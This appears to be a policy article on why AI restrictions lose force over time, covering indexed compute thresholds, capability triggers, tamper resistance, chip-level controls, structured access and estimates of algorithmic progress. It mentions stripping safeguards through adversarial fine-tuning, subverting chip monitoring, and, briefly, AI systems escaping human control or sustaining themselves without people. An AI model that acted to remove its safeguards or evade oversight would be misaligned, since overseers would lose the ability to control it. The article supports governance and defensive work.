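# Keeping AI restrictions effective over time: indexed thresholds, capability triggers, tamper resistance, chip mechanisms and structured access

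## Why restrictions on AI lose force, and five ways to slow the loss

Restrictions on artificial intelligence limit who can build, obtain or use models capable of serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They include laws, company policies and technical safeguards that a developer builds into the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. Nearly all depend on facts that were true when they were created, such as how much computing power a dangerous model took to train, how few firms had one, and what a given model could and could not do. Those facts can change within months. Safeguard decay is the decline in a fixed restriction's protective effect as technology and access change.

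Legislators, companies and researchers have proposed five ways to keep AI restrictions effective for longer: thresholds that move as training gets cheaper, rules that depend on tests of capability, safeguards that survive attempts to remove them, controls built into AI chips, and access to models through channels the developer controls.

### Weights, training and the counting of compute

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe training as a long series of corrections in which the network processes an example and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its error. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights are stored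 as a file. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, so anyone who has a copy can easily make another.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to specialise a model or to shape how it responds, including which requests it refuses. It usually takes around 1% of the computation of pre-training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model too. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to remove a safeguard or to restore a capability that the developer withheld.

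Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a person's question. It needs far less hardware than training. In Barnett's example, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a few. The computation per answer can vary because "reasoning" models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and extra steps often improve the result on hard problems. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can carry out a long task.

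Regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines these as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", the format computers usually use for numbers with a fractional part. The count is a total for the whole run and is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 such chips a year, and somewhat longer in practice because real training runs fall short of the rated speed.

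A compute threshold is a rule that applies to a model once its training has used more than a stated number of FLOP. Training compute is only an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to come with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still defend using it because a developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets.

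### Three routes of decay

The compute needed for any fixed capability falls every year as researchers find better training methods. Algorithmic progress is this yearly fall, written as a factor. At 3x per year, a capability that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP takes 3 × 10^25 a year later and 10^25 the year after that, at which point a rule for models above 10^25 no longer covers it. Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, the programmer Andrej Karpathy compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with a model that cost about $73 to train and scores slightly higher on the same set of tests. (The comparison is in dollars, so it mixes better algorithms with cheaper chips.)

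*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each actor gets more performance for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new dangerous capability first, and it then spreads to actors with smaller budgets.

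Releasing a model's weights is a separate route, and it spares recipients the cost of training. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on several benchmarks. From then on, a restriction on o1 did little to stop anyone willing to use R1 for the same purpose. Nobody can recall weights after release. Hosting sites can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users, but copies remain on other people's machines and the developer cannot make their owners install a fix. The capability lag is the time between closed models first reaching a level and open-weight models matching it. Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year on prominent benchmarks. Distillation, in which a developer trains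 a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can shorten this lag, even when the teacher is closed.

An existing model can also become more capable while its training compute, the figure that a threshold depends on, hardly changes. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, attributes this to longer reasoning, repeated sampling and scaffolds. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that spends more computation on each answer. These figures fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Ansari also found no duties tied to inference in the EU, US or UK regimes. A test result showing that a model cannot do something holds only for the tools and number of attempts that testers gave it, and a better scaffold may overturn it a few months later.

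### Five measures

An indexed threshold moves by a stated rule or scheduled review instead of staying at a fixed number. A legislature or regulator uses it to determine which training runs bring duties such as notification, testing and security. It is meant to keep pace as training gets cheaper. The EU threshold is only partly indexed. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes "high impact capabilities" in a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission must amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary, but the article gives no formula or date. It is also debatable whether a threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Heim and Koessler observe that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, because smaller runs produce more capable models. But falling costs also let less wealthy developers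 reach a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that the models it covers pose little risk.

A capability trigger is a rule that applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, however much compute was used to train it. For now, developers mostly apply such triggers to themselves, through published frameworks that commit them to certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability level. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Depending on the framework, a trigger may restrict a model's release or require tighter security around its weights. Cheaper training does not weaken a capability trigger. Scaffolds and extra inference need not weaken it either, provided that testers use them in elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. But tests come late, because nobody can test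 a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as a first filter to find the models that deserve scrutiny, and let capability tests decide which protections those models need.

Tamper resistance is how much further training or other modification a safeguard can withstand once someone has the model's weights. It is meant to keep safeguards working after the weights are released, and only the developer can build it in, before the release. Researchers have tried to achieve it by training models to make adversarial fine-tuning harder, and by filtering hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Neither method stops other developers from releasing a comparable model without such protection.

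A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware or its server that reports on or limits the chip's use. Chipmakers would build it, probably because a government required them to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the proposals into monitoring, verification and enforcement. A counter of the operations a chip performs is a monitoring mechanism. A cryptographic proof that a training run matched its description would be verification, and a chip that halts at a preset number of FLOP would be enforcement. Barnett also proposes location tracking, in which chips must securely attest to their location to function. All of these restrict the supply of computing power. They could help as training gets cheaper, because a regulator who lowers a threshold has to watch smaller clusters of chips, and regulators now rely on figures that developers report. They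 are much weaker against models whose weights are already public, because running a model takes so few chips.

Structured access lets people use a model through a channel the developer controls, without handing over the weights. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in *Structured access* (2022), which describes "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a system instead of open dissemination. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane recommends it to laboratories that face a dilemma over how to share what they build. Access can range from a chat application alone to an interface that accepts requests from customers' own software, or one that also lets customers fine-tune the model. In each case, the developer can monitor use, cut off a customer and fix a fault for everyone at once. Structured access mainly addresses the release of weights, but it also gives the developer some control over extra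 inference, because every request passes through the developer's channel. The protection lasts until someone steals the weights or another developer publishes comparable ones.

Thresholds and triggers preserve the scope of a rule, tamper resistance protects a released model, chip mechanisms guard a supply of hardware, and structured access guards the channel through which people use a model. Suppose a company trains a capable model just below a compute threshold and posts the weights. If a regulator lowers the threshold a month later, the rule will cover the company's next model but won't affect copies people have already downloaded. Location reports from every large data centre would not reveal a copy running on a private workstation. A capability trigger might have prevented the release if the company had tested the model first and followed its own policy. After the release, only the tamper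 resistance the company built in, if any, can still limit what people do with those copies. If the company had kept the weights and sold access instead, the security of its servers would matter far more than tamper resistance.

### What "buying time" can mean

The usual case for such measures is that they buy time, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

Calendar delay is the number of months or years before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Pilz and colleagues argue that efforts to limit the harm depend on the time between large developers discovering such a capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. During this time, called the adaptation window, defenders might use the most advanced models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The window lasts until the capability is widely available, so it can differ from the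 capability lag, which ends as soon as an open-weight model matches the closed one, even if few people can yet use that model.

Added cost is the extra money, chips, fine-tuning steps or hours of skilled work that a measure forces a single attacker to use. Laboratory tests of tamper resistance estimate this cost, but they don't show when the measure will lose force.

Earlier warning gives a regulator more time. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, justifies the early date by noting that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute up front. The regulator can therefore receive notice before the model exists, although notice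 alone does not delay the model.

Results in one of these units do not convert directly into another. Suppose a measure multiplies by nine the compute an attacker needs to train a dangerous model. If algorithmic progress runs at 3x per year, the obstacle lasts two years. At 60x per year, the top of the range of estimates that Barnett cites, it lasts a little over six months. This conversion assumes a single attacker working alone on a constant budget, but attackers can share their work. Once one of them has stripped the safeguard from an open-weight model and posted the result, everyone else only has to download it. A safeguard may therefore be expensive for the first attacker to remove and still add very little calendar delay. Likewise, two weeks' notice to a regulator delays a release only if the regulator has the power to postpone it.

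## Formal models of how long a restriction lasts

The calculation that converts a compute multiple into years also gives how long a compute threshold lasts. It needs only a starting margin and a rate of algorithmic progress. The rate is hard to estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it.

### A fixed threshold

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with C FLOP, and a rule covers models trained with more than T. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer needs C/g^t after t years. The capability slips under the threshold once C/g^t equals T, so the threshold's life in years is

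t = log(C/T) / log(g)

If C = 10^26 and T = 10^25, the EU's figure, the threshold lasts about 2.1 years at 3x per year, one year at 10x, and 0.56 years (just under seven months) at 60x. These rates are assumptions that span the range Barnett cites. Researchers estimate such rates mainly by finding later models that match an earlier model's results with less compute.

How long the restriction lasts depends on the logarithm of the margin, so a stricter starting threshold extends it less than one might expect. Lowering T to 10^24 brings runs a tenth of the size under the rule, which means more paperwork. It extends the restriction by 2.1 years at 3x a year, but by only seven months at 60x.

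The smooth decline is a simplification, because algorithmic progress can come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that Barnett builds on, quotes an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by 7.2x on its own. A jump of that size on the first day would reduce the margin to 1.4x, and at 3x a year the threshold would last less than four months instead of 2.1 years. Gains made outside pre-training also reduce the margin. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which would use up the whole margin in the example.

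Their own experiments suggest that the formula can also be too pessimistic. They trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. Moving from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at an easy error target and 29 at a harder one, so the reduction grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they could account for a gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x per year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over roughly the same period may have been only 20x. If so, no single g is right at every scale, and a rate measured on frontier models overstates how fast small developers catch up. However, this is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they considered no methods newer than 2023. *A Rosetta Stone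 for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, had too few suitable models to test whether the rate depends on scale.

The rate may also depend on the restriction itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that under a lasting compute limit they might find methods suited to small ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress under a cap, since researchers need compute to run experiments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that automated research could speed up progress. A g estimated from years of unrestricted growth is therefore an unreliable guide to the rate under a cap.

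### A threshold that moves

If the regulator lowers the threshold by a factor of h each year, the ratio of the compute requirement to the threshold shrinks by a factor of g/h each year instead of g, and the restriction lasts log(C/T) / log(g/h) years. If h is at least as large as g, the requirement never falls below the threshold. The table uses the same starting figures. Its last column shows how long a threshold that falls at exactly the true rate takes to drop from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP.

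| True rate of progress | Life of a fixed threshold | Life if lowered 3x per year | Time for an exact index to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x per year | 2.1 years | no limit | 6.3 years |
| 10x per year | 1.0 year | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 60x per year | 0.56 years | 0.77 years | 1.7 years |

An index set at the wrong rate quickly becomes inaccurate. If the law sets the rate at 3x a year but the true rate is 10x, the threshold after two years is about 1.1 × 10^24 instead of 10^23, which is 11 times too lenient. At a true rate of 60x, it would be 400 times too lenient. If the law instead sets the rate at 10x and the true rate is 3x, the threshold after two years would catch runs 11 times smaller than intended, most of them presumably harmless.

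A regulator could measure the rate instead of guessing it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any previous model. This would correct for jumps like the transformer, but only after somebody has trained the more efficient model and disclosed it. The proposal doesn't specify which tests to use.

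Even a perfectly indexed threshold eventually falls to a level where nobody can monitor all the hardware it covers. Glenn Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates that one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second at its peak. Over a year that comes to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 10^22 if training achieves a third of the peak. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would therefore cover anyone who trains a model on one such chip for a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of treaty proposals, lists that same level as the point at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring, which leaves the threshold little room to fall. The treaty's drafters expect that continued progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They consider monitoring those computers undesirable even if it were possible, so they also want to restrict research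 into better algorithms.

The times in the last column are probably too long because they hold the chip fixed. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, or 1.4x per year. With that improvement included, the budget that buys one H100 today would meet the falling threshold after 4.8 years at 3x, not 6.3. A regulator may also lose track of clusters well before they shrink to a single chip. If a hundred chips can escape notice, the floor is 10^24, and an exact index reaches it in 2.1, 1.0 and 0.56 years, the same times that a fixed threshold would have lasted.

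### Who gets there first, and who follows

The formula gives the date on which a rule stops covering a capability, but not who will have the capability by then. Pilz and colleagues' model addresses this with an access effect and a performance effect. A developer's spending buys an amount of compute that depends on hardware prices, and that compute yields a level of performance that depends on algorithms. Every year, a given amount of spending buys more compute and a given amount of compute yields more performance. As a result, reaching a given level of performance takes less spending (the access effect), and a given amount of spending yields higher performance (the performance effect).

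Their illustration has three kinds of actor and a "Capability X" that appears above a certain level of performance. At first nobody can afford it. After one round of improvement the largest spender can, after a second mid-sized companies can, and after a third individuals can, by which time the largest spender has moved on to something better. The delay before others catch up to Capability X follows the same logarithmic formula as before. If algorithms improve 3x and hardware 1.4x per year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches the capability 3.2 years after the leader. If algorithms improve 10x per year instead, the delay is 1.7 years.

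This helps regulators to the extent that dangerous capabilities require high general performance, but some may not. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year, and similar tools could matter for biological weapons. Also, without rigorous testing, the first developer to train a dangerous model may learn what it can do only after many people are using it, and by then much of the adaptation window has passed.

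The basic model holds spending constant, gives everyone the same algorithms and lets actors use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead but does not delay when a small developer reaches a fixed capability. Keeping algorithms secret does delay it. Released or stolen weights cut the delay to almost nothing, however large the gap in budgets.

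Whether the lead itself lasts is disputed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will make capabilities converge. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which generalises their model, gives the gap in prediction error as A(C_small^−α − C_large^−α), where C_small and C_large are the two developers' effective training compute and α lies between 0 and 1. Both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows. If two developers start level and one keeps scaling faster, the gap therefore grows, peaks and then shrinks towards zero. A small gap in prediction error could still be decisive in a contest between attacker and defender. That matters for any plan that relies on leading models to defend against weaker ones, but much less for a restriction on a fixed capability, because such a restriction decays whether or not the leaders stay ahead.

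### What defenders do with the time

If a fixed capability will spread anyway, the value of a restriction depends on what people do before it does. Helen Toner builds a strategy on this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner distinguishes frontier targets, such as knowing how close the leading developers are to some milestone, from fixed-capability targets, such as stopping a novice from hacking the power grid. Frontier targets involve a few enormous training runs, while fixed-capability targets get harder to meet every year, as if advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

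Toner instead proposes making the most of an "adaptation buffer". This is the adaptation window, except that it starts once there is a clear forecast that a dangerous capability is coming, which may be before the capability appears. Defenders can lengthen the buffer at either end. Limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, make it end later. Better forecasting, including trials of how much a model helps novices with biological tasks, makes it start earlier without burdening legitimate users.

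*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for using the buffer. It traces harm along a chain in which someone develops a capability, the capability diffuses, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. Thresholds, safeguards and controlled access act on the first two links, while adaptation acts on the rest through avoidance, defence and remedy. For a terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure, avoidance might mean better detection of intruders and international agreements to prosecute them, defence might mean using AI to find and patch flaws, and remedy might mean backup power for hospitals. Society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and implementing and measuring them, and the paper defines resilience as the capacity to repeat this cycle.

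The framework contains no equations, but it implies that a buffer is long enough only if the cycle can finish before the buffer ends. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that institutions may be too slow, and note that societies took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood. Early evidence from AI is not encouraging either. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions*, a review of the months that followed, found that new models had sped up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair. An article in Lawfare adds that buffers delay the benefits of new models and make developers' claims about them harder to check.

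The draft treaty rejects adaptation as a main strategy, on the expectation that for at least one AI-enabled technology, possibly biological weapons, attack will stay cheap and defence infeasible, so more time would not help much. Toner concedes much of this, acknowledging that the buffer may be too short if progress is very fast, that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking, and that the argument covers misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control.

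### When withholding delays the wrong people

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) replaces the single date of wide availability used so far with a separate date for each group. In the paper, a laboratory has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses among four policies: hosted access under its control, early copies for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, or open weights with minimal restrictions. While the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries look for a substitute, which they might steal, distil, train themselves or download from a foreign developer. Ordinary defenders look for one too. The time each group takes to find a substitute is random, with a constant rate of success per year (λ_S for the adversaries and λ_D for the defenders), so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative baseline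 sets λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, giving average waits of 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 years for the defenders.

The first of five propositions concerns how long each group has the capability under restriction, with later years discounted at a rate ρ. This discounted time is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more of it than defenders exactly when λ_S exceeds λ_D. At the baseline, where ρ is 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, a fairly small advantage for adversaries.

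The second proposition covers what immediate release would add by a given date. A group gains little if it would probably have found a substitute by then. Its expected gain is q·e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group, λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and t is the time since release. After one year at the baseline rates, and with equal usefulness, release adds 0.39 units to adversaries and 0.50 to defenders, so by this measure withholding hurts defenders more. Commey also shows that the result reverses easily. If the adversaries' rate (λ_S) is 0.2 and the defenders' rate (λ_D) is 1.5, release gives adversaries 3.7 times as much as defenders. Even when adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5), they gain more from release if the model is five times as useful to them.

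The decision to release also depends on opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find substitutes and so gain almost the full value of a public model. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The third proposition combines these considerations in a simplified linear version of the model. There may be a critical value of λ_S above which open release is better than control, but if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, control is better however fast the sophisticated adversaries are. Under the fourth proposition, the critical value falls when many independent defenders make one another's work more productive, provided release actually widens their reach.

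The fifth is the most useful for judging limited releases, because it puts a number on the adaptation buffer. If selected defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the laboratory publishes the weights after τ years, the chance that they finish before both the adversaries and the public have the model is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

In Commey's model, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time at the baseline defender speed (μ = 2.5). With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ_S = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an infinitely long head start barely helps. Once the head start reaches a certain length, only faster patching improves the odds.

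Commey then compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. The share for controlled access varied between 7.7% and 32.3% when the permitted ranges were narrowed or widened, and Commey has no measured values for the main inputs, including both substitution rates.

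Two of the assumptions don't match how substitutes arrive. Commey treats the waiting times as independent, which excludes shocks that hit both groups together. A strong open-weight release is such a shock, because it gives everyone with the hardware to run it a substitute on the same day, and much of the adversaries' advantage then disappears. The constant rate also conflicts with the threshold formula, because falling training costs imply that a substitute is very unlikely in the first months and increasingly likely later. If so, a restriction protects more in its early months than Commey's model implies, and less in its later months.

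### Losses that are hard to reverse

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. A threshold set too high can be lowered the next year, but published model weights can't be recalled. The regime Barnett considers would ban training above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that undermines the threshold.

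| Barnett's rating | Ways of losing the option to restrain AI |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
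| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can sustain themselves without people |

Most of the reversible losses are political. The nearly irreversible ones involve knowledge or files, which are easy to copy. Barnett counts the development of a dangerous model as nearly irreversible even before its release, because training leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett also maps which losses lead to others, and eight of the other fourteen can directly cause the development of such a model. Several of those eight are reversible or difficult to reverse, so a failure that a government could in principle repair, such as subverted chip monitoring, may lead to one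 that is nearly irreversible.

The map has no dates or probabilities, and the ratings are one researcher's judgement. Barnett argues that dates are not available because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell what a model will be able to do until it is trained. Governments may therefore discover a point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett concludes that they should act early. This conclusion depends on wanting very high assurance, and Barnett accepts that the measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much less. For example, a government that only wants a year to secure its power grid could still have that year despite several of these losses.

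## Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

An index that lowers a compute threshold on a schedule needs a rate. Published central estimates of this rate run from about 2x to 60x per year. Some of the disagreement is noise from small and poor datasets. The rest comes from researchers using "algorithmic progress" for several different quantities, only one of which determines how fast a threshold decays.

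### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separates two of these quantities in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that a model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much better methods would improve the leading models if compute stayed constant. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe, because one developer trains a model and another later matches it with less compute. Frontier progress is harder to observe because it depends on counterfactuals, such as how a 2012 design would have performed if trained with 2023's compute. Researchers estimate it by training small versions of old designs and extrapolating.

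The two rates can differ a lot. A follower can train on the outputs of the model it wants to match, already knows that the goal is reachable, and may have read how the leader got there. These advantages speed up catch-up without necessarily moving the frontier. But if extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, a better method may achieve as much as a very large multiple of the compute.

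A compute threshold becomes outdated through catch-up, as developers reach an existing capability with smaller training runs. They can do this with better algorithms, cleaner data or imitation of other models. Frontier progress matters for other questions, such as when leading developers will reach a new capability and whether AI that automates research could accelerate its own improvement. Much of the research on rates of progress comes from the debate over that last question, so its results don't transfer directly to thresholds.

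### Fitting a formula to a decade of models

The earliest estimates came from retraining published models. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown reimplemented image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, took 44x less compute by 2019, a reduction of about 1.7x per year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical fit instead. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error L in guessing the next piece of text from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

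L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, so after t years N counts as N·e^(at) and D as D·e^(bt). Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

They compared about 90 versions of the formula on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, checking how well each version predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. The widely quoted figure of 3x per year comes from this estimate, though 2.7x is closer. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to 6.3x to 1.8x per year.

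The estimate covers only pre-training, and it can't separate better data from better use of the same data. Developers also scaled up while improving their methods, which makes the two contributions hard to tell apart. In a February 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the paper, added that the fit assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. This is clearly false, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval widens to between 1.5x and 64x per year.

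*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces prediction error with a capability score built from 38 benchmarks. It models capability as k·log(F) + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. Estimating k requires families of models trained with one recipe at several sizes, and only three qualified, all from Meta's Llama series. Their average k is 0.168, and b rises by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by about 6x per year (e^(0.297/0.168)). This estimate depends heavily on the choice of family, since Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x and the two older families give 4x and 5x.

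The 6x figure also excludes distilled models, because a student's training total omits the compute that went into its teacher. This exclusion makes sense for studying the frontier, but it makes the figure less suited to estimating threshold decay, because distillation is one of the main ways followers catch up.

### Drawing lines through the most efficient models

Scher's method measures catch-up directly, without a scaling law. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the rate of catch-up at that level. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median across levels was 16x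 per year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgement of each level was 57x per year, which the paper's title rounds to 60x.

The estimated rate varied widely by capability level, from 9x at a score of 20 to 17x at 30 and about 30,000x at 45. Each line is based on at most eight models, so two releases close together can produce an implausibly steep slope. Ho's review gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

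As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40x per year. But the newer model reasoned at length before answering, and it cost more to run. On a different set of benchmarks, the two models' base versions, which lacked the extra training for reasoning, were about equal. Some of the gain in the first comparison therefore came from shifting compute from training to use.

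Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that two large, inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove Scher's result. In his view, their developers had used extra compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any successor looked much more efficient. He suggested reporting one rate for catching up with such models and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

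Scher replied that score levels without either model still showed rates of 16x to 26x. Rerunning the analysis without them cut the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x. Shah then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but still considered the method unreliable because its results vary so much with choices that shouldn't matter. Shah also expected the method to overstate progress, since newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on their questions.

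The level with the 30,000x slope affects the estimate more than either of those models does. Without it, Scher's own weights give about 25x instead of 57x. The method also always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so an underestimate can set the trend. An early version gave 200x because of a few mistaken database entries.

Scher and Shah disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Both thought 3x was too low for catch-up, and each forecast the minimum compute needed by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model trained a year earlier with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher's forecast implied a 20x reduction and Shah's about 13x, with an 80% interval of roughly 4x to 63x.

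### What the gains consist of

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI review is 10x per year for all stages of training combined, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. But Ho finds it hard to see where such a large gain could come from. At 10x per year, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 imply a million-fold improvement, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

Better data probably explains much of the fall in compute. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Distillation can have an especially large effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the compute. These gains count in full towards threshold decay because the follower's training run is smaller, even though they may not be algorithmic in the usual sense. But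 distillation requires the follower to have a stronger model to learn from.

Byrnes (2026), who disclaims any expertise in training language models, makes the stronger claim in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better core algorithms have yielded less than a 10x gain in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer and one later correction to the balance between model size and data. On this account, the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the transformer's advantage over older designs, which grows with scale. If developers switched to the transformer in 2018 and then only built larger models, the statistics would show steady progress for years without any further invention.

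Byrnes's breakdown of Karpathy's cheap replica of GPT-2 is a useful test because it concerns one fixed capability over seven years. The cost fell about 600-fold. Byrnes's rough guess is that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from running it more efficiently, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. Only the algorithm and data improvements reduce the FLOP count, by 40x together. That is about 1.7x per year, far below Scher's headline rates of 16x and 60x.

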